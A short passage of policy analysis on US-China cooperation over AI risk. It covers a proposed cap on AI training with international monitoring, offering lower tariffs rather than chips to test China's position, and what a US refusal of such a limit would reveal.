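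The exchange of testing practices that Bessent promised is a modest start. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the dialogue at about that level, as an exchange between technical experts and senior officials, with no negotiation and no discussion of export controls. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University also thinks that discussing chips elsewhere may improve the atmosphere. That is probably right, but with chips excluded, negotiators would be unable to find out whether a better offer on them would change China's position.

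If China rejected a cap on AI training, negotiators could test whether the terms were part of the problem by offering the same cap and monitoring with lower tariffs. Offering chips instead would make a poor test, because a government that planned to cheat would especially want them. If China accepted, that would suggest the dispute was partly about terms, but it would not prove that China meant to comply, so the monitoring would still have to be able to detect cheating.

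The equivalent test for the United States is whether it would accept a limit that preserves its lead. If it refused even though China had accepted close monitoring, the most likely explanation would be that it prefers to race. The refusal would still be evidence only of what that administration preferred at the time, and its successor might judge the danger differently.
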